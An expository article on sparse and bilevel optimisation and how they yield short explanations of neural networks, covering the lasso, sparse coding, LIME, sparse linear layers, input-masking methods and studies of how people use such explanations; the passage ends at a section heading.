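# Sparse and bilevel optimisation for simpler explanations of neural networks

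## Sparse and bilevel optimisation before they were used to explain networks

Sparse optimisation is the search for solutions in which most entries are zero. Bilevel optimisation deals with problems that have a second optimisation problem nested inside them. Statisticians, economists and engineers developed both before researchers began using them to produce readable explanations of neural networks.

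Suppose a network is given a 300-word film review and estimates a 0.94 probability that the reviewer liked the film. All 300 words affected that probability, as did millions of internal weights. A complete account would list them all and be too long to use. A short explanation might be that "superb" and "moving" raised the probability, "overlong" lowered it, and the other 297 words hardly mattered. Written as a vector with one number per word, that explanation has 297 zeros.

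Short explanations of networks come in four main kinds. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a weighted sum of a few words, that imitates the network either on all inputs or near one input. An input mask gives each part of the input a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of that part to keep, and the aim is to keep little without changing the prediction. A feature dictionary is a large learned set of directions, a few of which are enough to rebuild any one of the network's internal activations. A circuit is a small subnetwork that carries out, or appears to carry out, one behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off.

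### Simplicity and faithfulness

A short explanation can still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They illustrate the difference with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. They worry about cases such as a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but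 unfaithful reason for it.

Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself. A common test is erasure, which deletes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest to see whether the prediction changes, or keeps only those inputs to see whether it stays the same. If the film review's 0.94 really depended on "superb" and "moving", it should fall when they are deleted. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating the result as a yes or no, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. They call for degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between tasks and between regions of the input space.

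Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) and its companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, a table of sums gives the same answers as an adding machine but doesn't explain how the machine adds. Surrogates usually aim to match outputs, while work on dictionaries and circuits usually aims to match the steps, which is harder to check.

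Simplicity is just as hard to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways to measure it: the number of entities in the explanation, its description length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They are wary of counting entities because it is often unclear what one entity is, and because a count gives intricate and trivial objects the same weight. Three words from a review and three directions in activation space both count as three, though each direction might take a paragraph to describe. Sparse optimisation nevertheless starts from the count, because one can compute it without asking anybody, and so optimise it.

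### Selection and shrinkage

The L0 count of a vector x, written ‖x‖₀, is the number of its non-zero entries. Let f(x) be an error, for instance the gap between a surrogate's output and the network's. Tillmann, Bienstock and colleagues (2021), in *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization*, sort the problems that involve this count into three classes, which in slightly simplified notation are:

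- minimise ‖x‖₀ subject to f(x) ≤ δ (fewest parts for a tolerated error);
- minimise f(x) subject to ‖x‖₀ ≤ k (least error for a fixed number of parts);
- minimise f(x) + λ‖x‖₀ (a price λ on each part).

The first two are constrained forms and the last is the penalised form. All of them are hard to solve because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an entry leaves zero, so there is no slope to follow. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical, since there are 4,455,100 ways to pick just three words out of 300.

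The usual substitute for the L0 count is the L1 penalty, λ‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It is one of a family of penalties of the form Σ|xᵢ|^q. As q falls towards 0, the sum approaches the L0 count, while q = 2 gives the penalty used in ridge regression, an older method that shrinks coefficients without removing any. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, observes that q = 1 is the smallest value for which the constraint region is convex, meaning it has no dents where a search could get stuck. The L1 penalty is therefore the closest in this family to the L0 count that keeps the problem tractable.

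A small example shows what the substitution costs. Take the vector b = (3, 0.8, −0.5) and look for a sparse x close to it, by minimising half the squared distance plus a penalty of weight 1:

½‖x − b‖² + penalty(x)

Each entry can be solved separately. With the L1 penalty, if an entry's solution x is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives x − b + 1 = 0, so x = b − 1, which is positive only if b is above 1. Similarly, x is negative only if b is below −1. For b between −1 and 1, the minimum is at exactly 0. The 3 therefore becomes 2 and both small entries become 0, giving (2, 0, 0). *A survey of sparse representation* (2016) derives this rule, known as soft thresholding, for a general weight λ. The rule moves every entry towards zero by λ, stopping at zero.

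With the L0 penalty, keeping an entry b at its full value adds a penalty of 1 and no error, while setting it to zero adds an error of ½b² and no penalty. Keeping it is therefore better only when ½b² exceeds 1, that is, when |b| is above √2, about 1.414. Since ½b² is 4.5 for the 3, 0.32 for the 0.8 and 0.125 for the −0.5, only the 3 is kept, and the result is (3, 0, 0). This is hard thresholding, and *ℓ0 Factor Analysis* (2024) states the general cut-off, which for a weight λ in this set-up is √(2λ).

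Both penalties determine which entries stay nonzero, and in this example they keep the same ones. Only the L1 penalty also shrinks those entries towards zero. If the vector were an explanation, the L1 version would include the right feature but understate its effect by a third. *A Survey on Nonconvex Regularization Based Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery* (2018) treats this as the L1 penalty's bias problem and lists several penalties whose thresholding rules fall between soft and hard thresholding. A simpler fix is to use the L1 penalty only to choose the entries, then refit them without it.

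With hard thresholding, a tiny change in the data can add or remove a whole part of the explanation, because an entry of 1.41 becomes 0 while an entry of 1.42 stays 1.42. Soft thresholding turns the same two entries into 0.41 and 0.42. The jump in hard thresholding also causes problems for algorithms. *Compressed Sensing Recovery via Nonconvex Shrinkage Penalties* (2015) notes that hard thresholding leaves large entries unbiased but is very unstable inside a standard iterative solver.

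### Penalty versus constraint

It is tempting to think that a price per part and a limit on the number of parts are two routes to the same answers, and that one need only find the right price. For L1 this is true. For L0 it fails, and Tillmann and colleagues give a counterexample with just two variables. The error is

f(x) = (x₂ − 1)² + (x₁ + 2x₂)²

The all-zero solution has error 1. The best solution with one non-zero entry is (0, 0.2), with error 0.8, and the two-entry solution (−2, 1) has error 0. Adding a penalty of λ for each non-zero entry makes the totals 1, 0.8 + λ and 2λ. The one-entry solution has a lower total than the all-zero one only if λ is below 0.2, and a lower total than the two-entry one only if λ is above 0.8. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the penalised form never returns the best one-entry solution.

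Soussen, Idier and colleagues (2014), in *Homotopy based algorithms for ℓ0-regularized least-squares*, explain the failure geometrically. On a plot of the least achievable error against the number of nonzero entries, an L0 penalty finds only points on the lower convex boundary. The point for one entry, at an error of 0.8, lies above the straight line between its neighbours. With L1, the error and the penalty are both convex functions of x, so the corresponding curve is convex and every constrained solution has a matching penalty weight. In the example above, an L1 penalty of weight 1 gives (0, 0.1), which selects the entry that no L0 penalty can isolate, but at half its proper size.

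A person who wants the best explanation with five words should set the number of words to five, because a search over penalty weights may skip from four words to seven. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also prefer a constraint, but they apply it to faithfulness. They look for the least complex explanation whose faithfulness stays above a threshold that the user sets. They argue that a network, unlike a natural phenomenon, is available in full and without noise, so there is no need to combine complexity and error into one sum. The threshold and the measure of error are still matters of choice.

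### The lasso and sparse coding

Tibshirani introduced the lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") for linear regression. It minimises the squared prediction error subject to Σ|βⱼ| ≤ t, where the βⱼ are the coefficients and t is a bound that the analyst sets. Tibshirani wanted models to be readable as well as accurate, and wrote that with many predictors one would often like a smaller subset with the strongest effects. Choosing the best subset gives readable models, but small changes in the data can change them completely. Ridge regression is stable but sets no coefficients to zero. The lasso is a compromise between the two, and the case of two coefficients shows how it can set one to zero. The region |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ t is a square with its corners on the axes, and the elliptical contours of the error often touch it first at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The corresponding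 region for ridge regression is a circle, which has no corners.

Tibshirani's medical example used eight clinical measurements to predict the level of prostate-specific antigen in men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. The lasso and best-subset selection both kept only cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles. The lasso's coefficients were smaller than those of the full regression, as expected from soft thresholding, while those from subset selection tended to be larger.

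A simulation in the same paper is more informative because the right answer was known. Three of eight predictors mattered, and each data set had 20 observations. Subset selection found exactly those three in 24% of runs and the lasso in 2.5%, but the lasso's selection contained all three in 95.5% of runs, against 53.5% for subset selection. The lasso tended to include extra predictors, while subset selection tended to omit ones that mattered, which is probably the worse fault in an explanation. The lasso also had the lowest prediction error in this simulation. In another, where all eight predictors had small effects, ridge regression was clearly the most accurate. A sparse model loses accuracy when the situation it describes is not sparse, and a neural network's behaviour may not be sparse in the terms used to explain it.

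Sparse coding began with a question about the brain. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, oriented patches of light and dark at particular scales, and Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a preference for sparseness alone could account for this. They wrote each image patch I as a weighted sum of basis functions φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and minimised

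E = ‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

where S is a cost that favours few active coefficients and σ is a scaling constant. They tried three versions of S, the absolute value among them, with similar results. The basis functions themselves were unknown. For each patch the algorithm first found the best coefficients for the current φᵢ, and then adjusted the φᵢ slightly to lower the average cost over many patches.

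They trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the functions had become localised, oriented edges and bars at several scales, much like the cells' receptive fields, although the algorithm had no built-in information about edges. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. This result is a large part of why later researchers hoped that applying the same pressure towards sparsity to a network's activations would yield meaningful parts. It is suggestive evidence at most, because photographs consist largely of edges, and a network's activations may not be made up of such simple parts.

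Sparse coding also nests one minimisation inside another. The inner one finds the coefficients for each patch, and the outer one finds the basis functions, with an objective that depends on those coefficients.

### One optimisation inside another

The general form of such nesting came from economics. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, traces it to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modified Cournot's older model of two firms selling the same good. In Cournot's model, each firm chooses its output as the best response to the other's. Stackelberg let one firm, the leader, work out in advance how the other, the follower, would respond. Suppose the price minus the unit cost is 12 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the outputs. In Cournot's model, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. In Stackelberg's, the leader knows that the follower will answer any q₁ with (12 − q₁)/2, so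 it can substitute that formula into its own profit and maximise over q₁ alone. The leader then produces 6 and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9.

In symbols, a bilevel problem is

minimise F(x, y) over x ∈ X, subject to y ∈ S(x), where S(x) = argmin { f(x, y) : y ∈ K(x) }

Here x is the outer variable (the leader's decision) and F is the outer objective. The inner variable y must minimise the inner objective f for the given x, within the allowed set K(x), and S(x) is the set of all such minimisers. Sinha, Malo and Deb (2017), in *A Review on Bilevel Optimization*, identify a second origin of the field in mathematical programming. There, Bracken and McGill (1973), in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*, studied problems whose constraints contain optimisation problems, without needing rival firms.

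The definition is incomplete when the inner problem has several solutions, because F may differ between them. Salas gives a case in which the leader minimises |x| + y, while the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. At x = 0 every y is optimal for the follower, so the leader's objective could take any value from 0 to 1. The optimistic version of the problem assumes the tie breaks in the leader's favour, which makes x = 0 the solution. The pessimistic version assumes the tie breaks against the leader. The leader's objective can then get arbitrarily close to 0 with small negative x but never reach it, so no exact solution exists. Similar ties arise between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two analyses of the same model on the same algorithmic task that each appeared valid but proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms.

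Many machine learning problems are bilevel, though often nobody calls them that. Choosing the bound t in the lasso is an example. The inner problem fits the coefficients for a given t, and the outer problem picks the t whose fit best predicts held-out data. Tibshirani searched a grid of 15 values of t with five splits of the data, which took 75 complete fits to choose one number. A grid search is infeasible with thousands of outer variables, so one needs the hypergradient, which is the gradient of the outer objective, accounting for how the inner solution changes with the outer variables.

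*An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) describes how choosing a small, informative subset of a large training set can be written as a sparse bilevel problem. The outer variable is a vector w with one weight per training example. A weight of zero leaves the example out, and an L1 constraint ‖w‖₁ ≤ k keeps the selection small. The inner problem trains a model on the weighted examples, and the outer problem chooses w to minimise that model's error on separate validation data.

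The same structure appears when the parts of an explanation take the place of the training examples. The explanation is often the solution to an optimisation problem, such as finding the surrogate with the least error or the smallest mask that preserves a prediction. Its quality then depends on a second optimisation, for instance training a student model to predict the network's outputs using the explanation.

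## Sparse linear models fitted to a network's predictions, from 2016

Tibshirani fitted the lasso to measurements, such as patients' test results. Fitting it to a neural network's outputs instead yields a surrogate for the network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used this idea in LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), which explains one prediction at a time. A weighted sum of a few words may come close to the network's outputs on texts that differ only a little from the one being explained, but it cannot match the whole network. LIME needs only outputs, so it works for any classifier.

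### How LIME builds an explanation

Take again the 300-word film review to which a network gives a 0.94 probability of being positive. LIME explains that number in five steps.

1. It describes the review as a list of ones, one for each word. Turning a one into a zero deletes the word. For images, each one stands for a patch of similar pixels, and a zero greys out the patch.
2. It creates thousands of shortened reviews by choosing at random how many words to keep and then which ones. It runs the network on each of them.
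3. It gives each shortened review z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It runs the lasso on the weighted data, relaxing the penalty until K words have non-zero coefficients.
5. It discards the lasso's coefficients and refits those K words by weighted least squares, which removes the shrinkage.

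Write f(z) for the network's output on a shortened review and z′ for the matching list of ones and zeros. LIME is then looking for the weights w that

minimise Σ π(z) (f(z) − w·z′)² subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ K

This is the constrained form of the L0 problem. Solving it exactly is intractable, so steps 4 and 5 approximate the solution, and the K words the lasso picks may not be the best K. With 5,000 samples, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining a prediction by Inception, a large image network of the time, took about ten minutes.

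Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set, in which "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

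Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness on models whose important features they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any input, and LIME with K = 10 recovered over 90% of those words on average. This was a favourable case, because these models were certain to have a sparse explanation. They acknowledge that a network may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no sparse linear surrogate is faithful. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the sampled versions of the input and showing it to the user.

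### The effect of kernel width, K and sampling

The choice of kernel can change the sign of a word's weight, as a two-word example shows. Suppose the review is "not bad", and the network's probability that it is positive is 0.8 for the full text, 0.5 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.6 for an empty text. If a linear surrogate with a constant term is fitted to these four versions and all four count equally, "not" gets a weight of +0.3 and "bad" gets −0.1. If instead the distance D is the number of deleted words and σ = 1, the versions count 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.02, and the weights become +0.65 for "not" and +0.25 for "bad".

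The word "bad" therefore counts against the review in a wide neighbourhood and in its favour in a narrow one. Both answers are correct, because deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the probability by 0.3, while adding "bad" to an empty text lowers it by 0.5, and the kernel determines how the surrogate averages the two effects. The explanation also depends on K. With K = 1 and the narrow kernel, "bad" disappears and the weight of "not" drops to 0.60.

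In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list five often unstated assumptions behind methods for scoring input features, including the choice of neighbourhood. They want researchers to report these assumptions with every result. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six scoring methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

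The random sampling in step 2 adds another source of variation. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight, but this weighting can leave few samples that affect the fit. LIME picks the number of words to keep uniformly at random, so for the 300-word review, only about 250 of 5,000 shortened versions (5%) are missing 15 words or fewer. Those 250 are missing seven or eight words on average, so any particular word is absent from only about six of them. If the kernel is narrow enough to ignore all the other samples, each word's weight depends on about six outputs of the network, and a second run with a new random draw could easily rank the words differently. A wider kernel gives steadier weights but describes a larger neighbourhood. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) likewise concludes that fitting a LIME explanation involves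 uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Probabilistic Linear Explanations

LIME's surrogate can also disagree with the network on the input it is meant to explain, because that input is only one of the thousands of samples used to fit it. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran rule this out in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026). They describe an input x by yes-or-no features coded as +1 and −1, and scale the network's output f(x) to lie between −1 and 1. An explanation is a vector of weights w with at most K non-zero entries that satisfies w·x = f(x), a condition they call anchoring. In their example, a bank's model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation is that a low debt ratio took 3 percentage points off and a short credit history added 11.

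Many sparse vectors meet the anchoring condition. Koriche and colleagues want the one with the lowest relevance error:

E[ ¼(f(z) − f(x))² | w·z = w·x ]

The relevance error is the average squared difference between the network's output on x and its output on the other inputs z for which the explanation gives the same value as for x (w·z = w·x). For a classifier with two classes, it is the probability that the network puts such an input in a different class from x. Unless some weights happen to cancel, w·z equals w·x only when z matches x on every feature the explanation includes, so the relevance error depends mostly on which features those are.

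They prove that minimising this error for a neural network is NP^PP-hard. A solver must search through all the ways to choose K features and, for each choice, effectively count how many of exponentially many inputs get a different output. NP^PP is the class of problems that combine such a search with such a count, and nobody expects an efficient exact algorithm for the hardest problems in it.

Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error, E[¼(w·z − f(z))²], which is essentially LIME's loss. It has no condition inside the expectation, so ordinary sampling can estimate it. They draw the inputs z by flipping each feature of x independently with probability 1/(1 + e^c), where a larger c gives a tighter neighbourhood. For any anchored explanation, they then show that

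relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−c))^K × fidelity error

The proof starts with the inputs where w·z = w·x. Anchoring gives w·z = f(x) on these inputs, so the two losses are identical there. The inputs include every z that matches x on the selected features, which happens with probability at least (1 + e^(−c))^(−K). Averaging over only these inputs can multiply the error by at most the inverse of their probability. With K = 5, that factor is at most 4.8 for c = 1 and 1.3 for c = 3. The converse does not hold, since an explanation can have a low relevance error and still fit badly elsewhere. The guarantee does not cover LIME, because the first step of the proof needs anchoring.

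Minimising the fidelity error is still NP-hard, and the paper gives two solvers. Mixed-integer programming finds the exact optimum on the sampled data, given enough time. Iterative hard thresholding repeatedly takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest vector that is both anchored and K-sparse.

They compared both with LIME on small networks trained on 16 tabular data sets with 12 to 1,652 binary features. They explained ten predictions per data set, with K = 5 and 5,000 samples. LIME failed to match the network's output on the explained input in all 160 cases. Its fidelity error was still often lower. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, it was 0.094, against 0.104 for the exact solver. LIME could achieve a lower error because it did not have to satisfy anchoring, and its advantage tended to be larger where it missed the network's output by more (a correlation of 0.92).

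On relevance, however, LIME did worse than the exact solver on 15 of the 16 data sets and tied on the other. Its error was 1.3 times as high at the median. On the Nomao data set, LIME's relevance error was 0.405, meaning that about 40% of the inputs indistinguishable from the original under LIME's explanation got the opposite class. The exact solver's error was 0.225.

Koriche and colleagues also varied the settings on four of the data sets. LIME had the higher relevance error for every K from 1 to 8 and for every neighbourhood they tried. Its error on COMPAS did not fall steadily as K grew, and at K = 8 it was about four times the exact solver's. Both new solvers did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. However, LIME ran at its default settings, and its designers did not aim for relevance as defined here, so the comparison favours methods built for that criterion.

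The exact solver proved its answer optimal for every prediction on data sets with up to 69 features, but for only two of 60 predictions on data sets with 149 or more. The thresholding solver took at most 0.14 seconds, and its answers were almost as good. A practical weakness is that the method splits an attribute such as income into up to four yes-or-no features, so five features may cover only two or three of the attributes a person would name.

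### Training networks to have sparse explanations

If a network's output really does depend on hundreds of inputs, no choice of solver will produce a short and accurate surrogate. Another approach is to change the network. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *The Neural LASSO*, add a penalty during training:

H(y, ŷ) + λ ‖∇ₓ H(u, ŷ)‖₁

The first term is the usual cross-entropy error between the correct label y and the prediction ŷ. The second term measures how certain the network is by comparing its prediction with a uniform guess u over all the classes, and takes the gradient of this measure with respect to the inputs. Each entry of the gradient is the effect of a small change in one input feature on the measure. The L1 penalty pushes most entries towards zero separately at each training example, so the network can still use different features for different inputs.

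Ross and colleagues count a feature as effective for an example if its gradient is at least a tenth of the largest gradient. The table compares ordinary networks with penalised ones. The first four scores are AUCs, meaning the chance that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the last two are accuracies.

| Data set | Inputs | Effective features, ordinary | Effective features, penalised | Score, ordinary | Score, penalised |
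|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 49 | 8 | 2 | 0.943 | 0.994 |
| Adult income | 89 | 35 | 9 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Sepsis deaths | 47 | 35 | 20 | 0.708 | 0.827 |
| Newsgroup posts | 5,000 | 4,167 | 35 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 408 | 166 | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 1,472 | 1,432 | 80.9% | 79.3% |

The synthetic data provide the clearest test, because Ross and colleagues built them so that two features determine the label, and which two depends on the region of the input space. The penalised network depended on two features on average. A linear lasso could do no better than chance on these data, since no single set of weights is right everywhere. The large gain on sepsis is less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary network had overfitted. An L1 penalty on its weights raised the score almost as much, to 0.816, though that network still used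 27 features.

The penalty hurt performance on the newsgroup posts and barely changed the number of features for CIFAR-10. Single pixels are probably the wrong features to count in photographs. The penalised networks also made less certain predictions. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which limits how fast certainty can change with the input, much as the lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps. They did not test the explanations on people.

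Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, leave most of the network alone. The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers have extracted. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 such features for each class. Wong and colleagues keep the features and refit only the weights β, using the elastic net, which combines the penalties of the lasso and ridge regression. For regression, the objective is

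(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ α‖β‖₁ + (1 − α) ½‖β‖₂² ]

where X holds the features of N training examples, y holds the targets, β₀ is a constant and α sets the mix of the two penalties. Classification uses a logistic version. The squared part makes strongly correlated features enter the model together. They fitted 100 values of λ, which took about six hours for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and kept the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

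Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 72.2%, with only 20 to 30 features per class. It fell from 91.5% to 90.4% on a sentiment task, and from 83.3% to 77.4% on a set of ten scene types. The accuracy of one classifier for insulting comments rose from 72.7% to 77.1%.

Wong and colleagues used an erasure test to show why they refitted the layer instead of listing the largest weights of the original. The original ImageNet layer scored 58.5% with only the ten strongest features per class, and still scored 55.2% with those ten removed. The sparse layer scored 69.8% with only its top ten and 10.8% without them. The original sentiment layer did little better than guessing with only its five strongest features (53.1%) and lost almost nothing without them (91.3%), so a reader would have learned very little from a list of those five about how the classifier worked.

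The sparse layer is a new model, though, so it may have faults that the original lacks. Wong and colleagues checked one case, a classifier of toxic comments that other researchers had retrained to stop it treating mentions of religions and nationalities as toxic. In the sparse version, such words counted as evidence that a comment was harmless. The original had the same fault to a lesser degree. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments changed the verdict to non-toxic 74.4% of the time in the sparse model and 62.2% of the time in the original.

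A count of 20 features also leaves out the work of interpreting them, because each feature is itself the output of a deep network. Wong and colleagues interpreted the features with LIME and with synthetic images that activate them strongly. Such images are often hard to interpret when they are made from ordinary vision networks, so the examples in the main part of their paper come from networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input.

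### Experiments with people

Wong and colleagues tested their layers on people. Crowd workers saw five features of an unnamed class, with their weights, and then had to pick which of three photographs the network gave the highest probability for that class. They were right in 63.0% of 1,000 tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original one, where guessing would give 33.3%. This is a test of simulability, which later researchers also scored with student models in place of people. The result shows that five features are a much better guide to a layer that uses 20 or 30 than to one that uses 2,048. It does not show that a shorter list is easier to use, because both groups saw five features.

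Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied the number of features in a linear model that people used to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Their four experiments had 3,800 participants in total. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models made the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment in the test, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model looked.

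In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not preregistered that last comparison, but they found the same result in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

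Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people would have done best to copy the model, but those with the short, visible version followed it no more closely than those with the long, hidden one.

The last apartments in the test were chosen so that the model would misprice them. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted far too high a price because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In both experiments, participants who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The number of features had no strong effect.

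Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two more experiments to find the reason. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and visible coefficients no longer did any harm. In the fourth, which used only the two-feature model, the harm returned, except among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers conclude that the extra information distracts people from unusual cases. If so, two coefficients are enough to distract them, and an even shorter explanation would not solve the problem.

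Ribeiro and colleagues got a more encouraging result with LIME. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. After the students saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

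In another test, crowd workers compared two versions of the newsgroup classifier using six-word explanations of six posts. They were good at identifying the version that scored higher on new web pages (69.0% against 57.3%), although it had scored lower on the original test data (88.6% against 94.0%). Neither experiment varied K, so the results support short explanations over none but don't show which length is best.

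Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Snow is plainly the wrong reason to call an animal a wolf, and anyone who sees it in the explanation can object, whereas the number of bathrooms is a sensible reason for a high price. The apartment model failed because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and even a short list of the features a model uses does not show what the model leaves out. The apartment study also involved laypeople and a single linear model, whose coefficients described it completely. A surrogate for a neural network adds its own errors, which users would also have to notice.

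## Searching for the few inputs that decide a prediction, from 2017

An input mask avoids a surrogate's errors by running the network itself on a reduced version of the input. For a mask m, with one weight for each pixel or word, the reduced input is

x̃ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ a

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and a is a filler, such as a plain colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. A weight of 1 keeps a pixel, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the filler.

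### One optimisation per image

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set out two ways to choose the mask. If f_c(x̃) is the network's score for class c, they are:

- preservation: minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(x̃)
- deletion: minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(x̃)

Preservation looks for the smallest region that is enough for the network to predict the class, and deletion looks for the smallest region whose removal prevents that prediction. Both use the L1 penalty in place of a count of pixels. Their answers can differ. For example, if either "superb" or "moving" were enough on its own to make the film review positive, preservation would keep one of them, but deletion would have to remove both.

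Fong and Vedaldi worked mainly on deletion, taking 300 gradient steps for each image. Without further restrictions, the optimiser often found masks that fooled the network instead of removing the object. One mask added swirls around the rim of a cup. Another added sharp artefacts to the sky but left the pole in the picture intact. The training data contained no such images, so the network's output on them is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary photographs. This objection applies to some degree to every method in this section, because a partly masked input rarely looks natural.

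To make such tricks harder, they optimised a coarse mask of 28 × 28 weights and enlarged it smoothly to the size of the image. They also shifted it at random by a few pixels and added a total variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring weights. To test the masks, they turned those for 5,000 images into simple on-off shapes and applied them with three fillers: blur, noise and a plain colour. The class score fell quickly with all three, although the optimiser had used only blur, so the masks did not depend on that filler alone. All three fillers are artificial, however.

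The method also exposed a mistaken association between spoons and chocolate sauce. For a picture that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then manually masked each object and found that hiding the spoon lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more. The training photographs for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

### A network that predicts the mask

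Hundreds of steps per image are too slow for video or for large collections. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a second network to produce the mask in one pass. It takes an image and a class, and its training minimises

λ₁TV(m) + λ₂AV(m) − log f_c(x with m kept) + λ₃ [f_c(x with m removed)]^λ₄

TV is total variation and AV is the average weight in the mask. The last two terms combine preservation and deletion, so the region has to be enough for the classifier to predict the class, and removing it has to prevent that prediction. The classifier stays fixed. After training on 250,000 photographs from ImageNet, the masking network could process more than 100 images a second.

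Dabkowski and Gal thought that optimising each mask separately overfits it to one image. A single network that produces the masks must learn rules that work on thousands of images, which makes tricks harder to learn, though still possible in principle. They also worried that a filler can add evidence. If it is green, for example, the classifier may treat it as grass and raise the probability of "giraffe". They therefore drew a new filler each time, using a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise.

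Early versions of the network masked the most prominent object, whatever class was requested. This had worked in training because the requested class was always the correct one. Dabkowski and Gal fixed it by requesting a wrong class 30% of the time and penalising any mask the network produced then.

They tested the masks by drawing a box around each one and comparing it with the box people had drawn around the object. With the same classifier, 36.9% of their boxes failed to match, against 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a box always placed at the centre of the image. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a mask that correctly picked out the spoon would count as an error.

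In a second, more direct test, they cropped the image to the smallest rectangle containing the mask, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it, which needs no filler. The score is log(area) − log(probability), with areas below 5% of the image counted as 5%, and lower is better. The masking network scored 0.318, compared with 0.284 for boxes drawn by people and 0.451 for a method based on the classifier's gradients.

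### Choosing whole words

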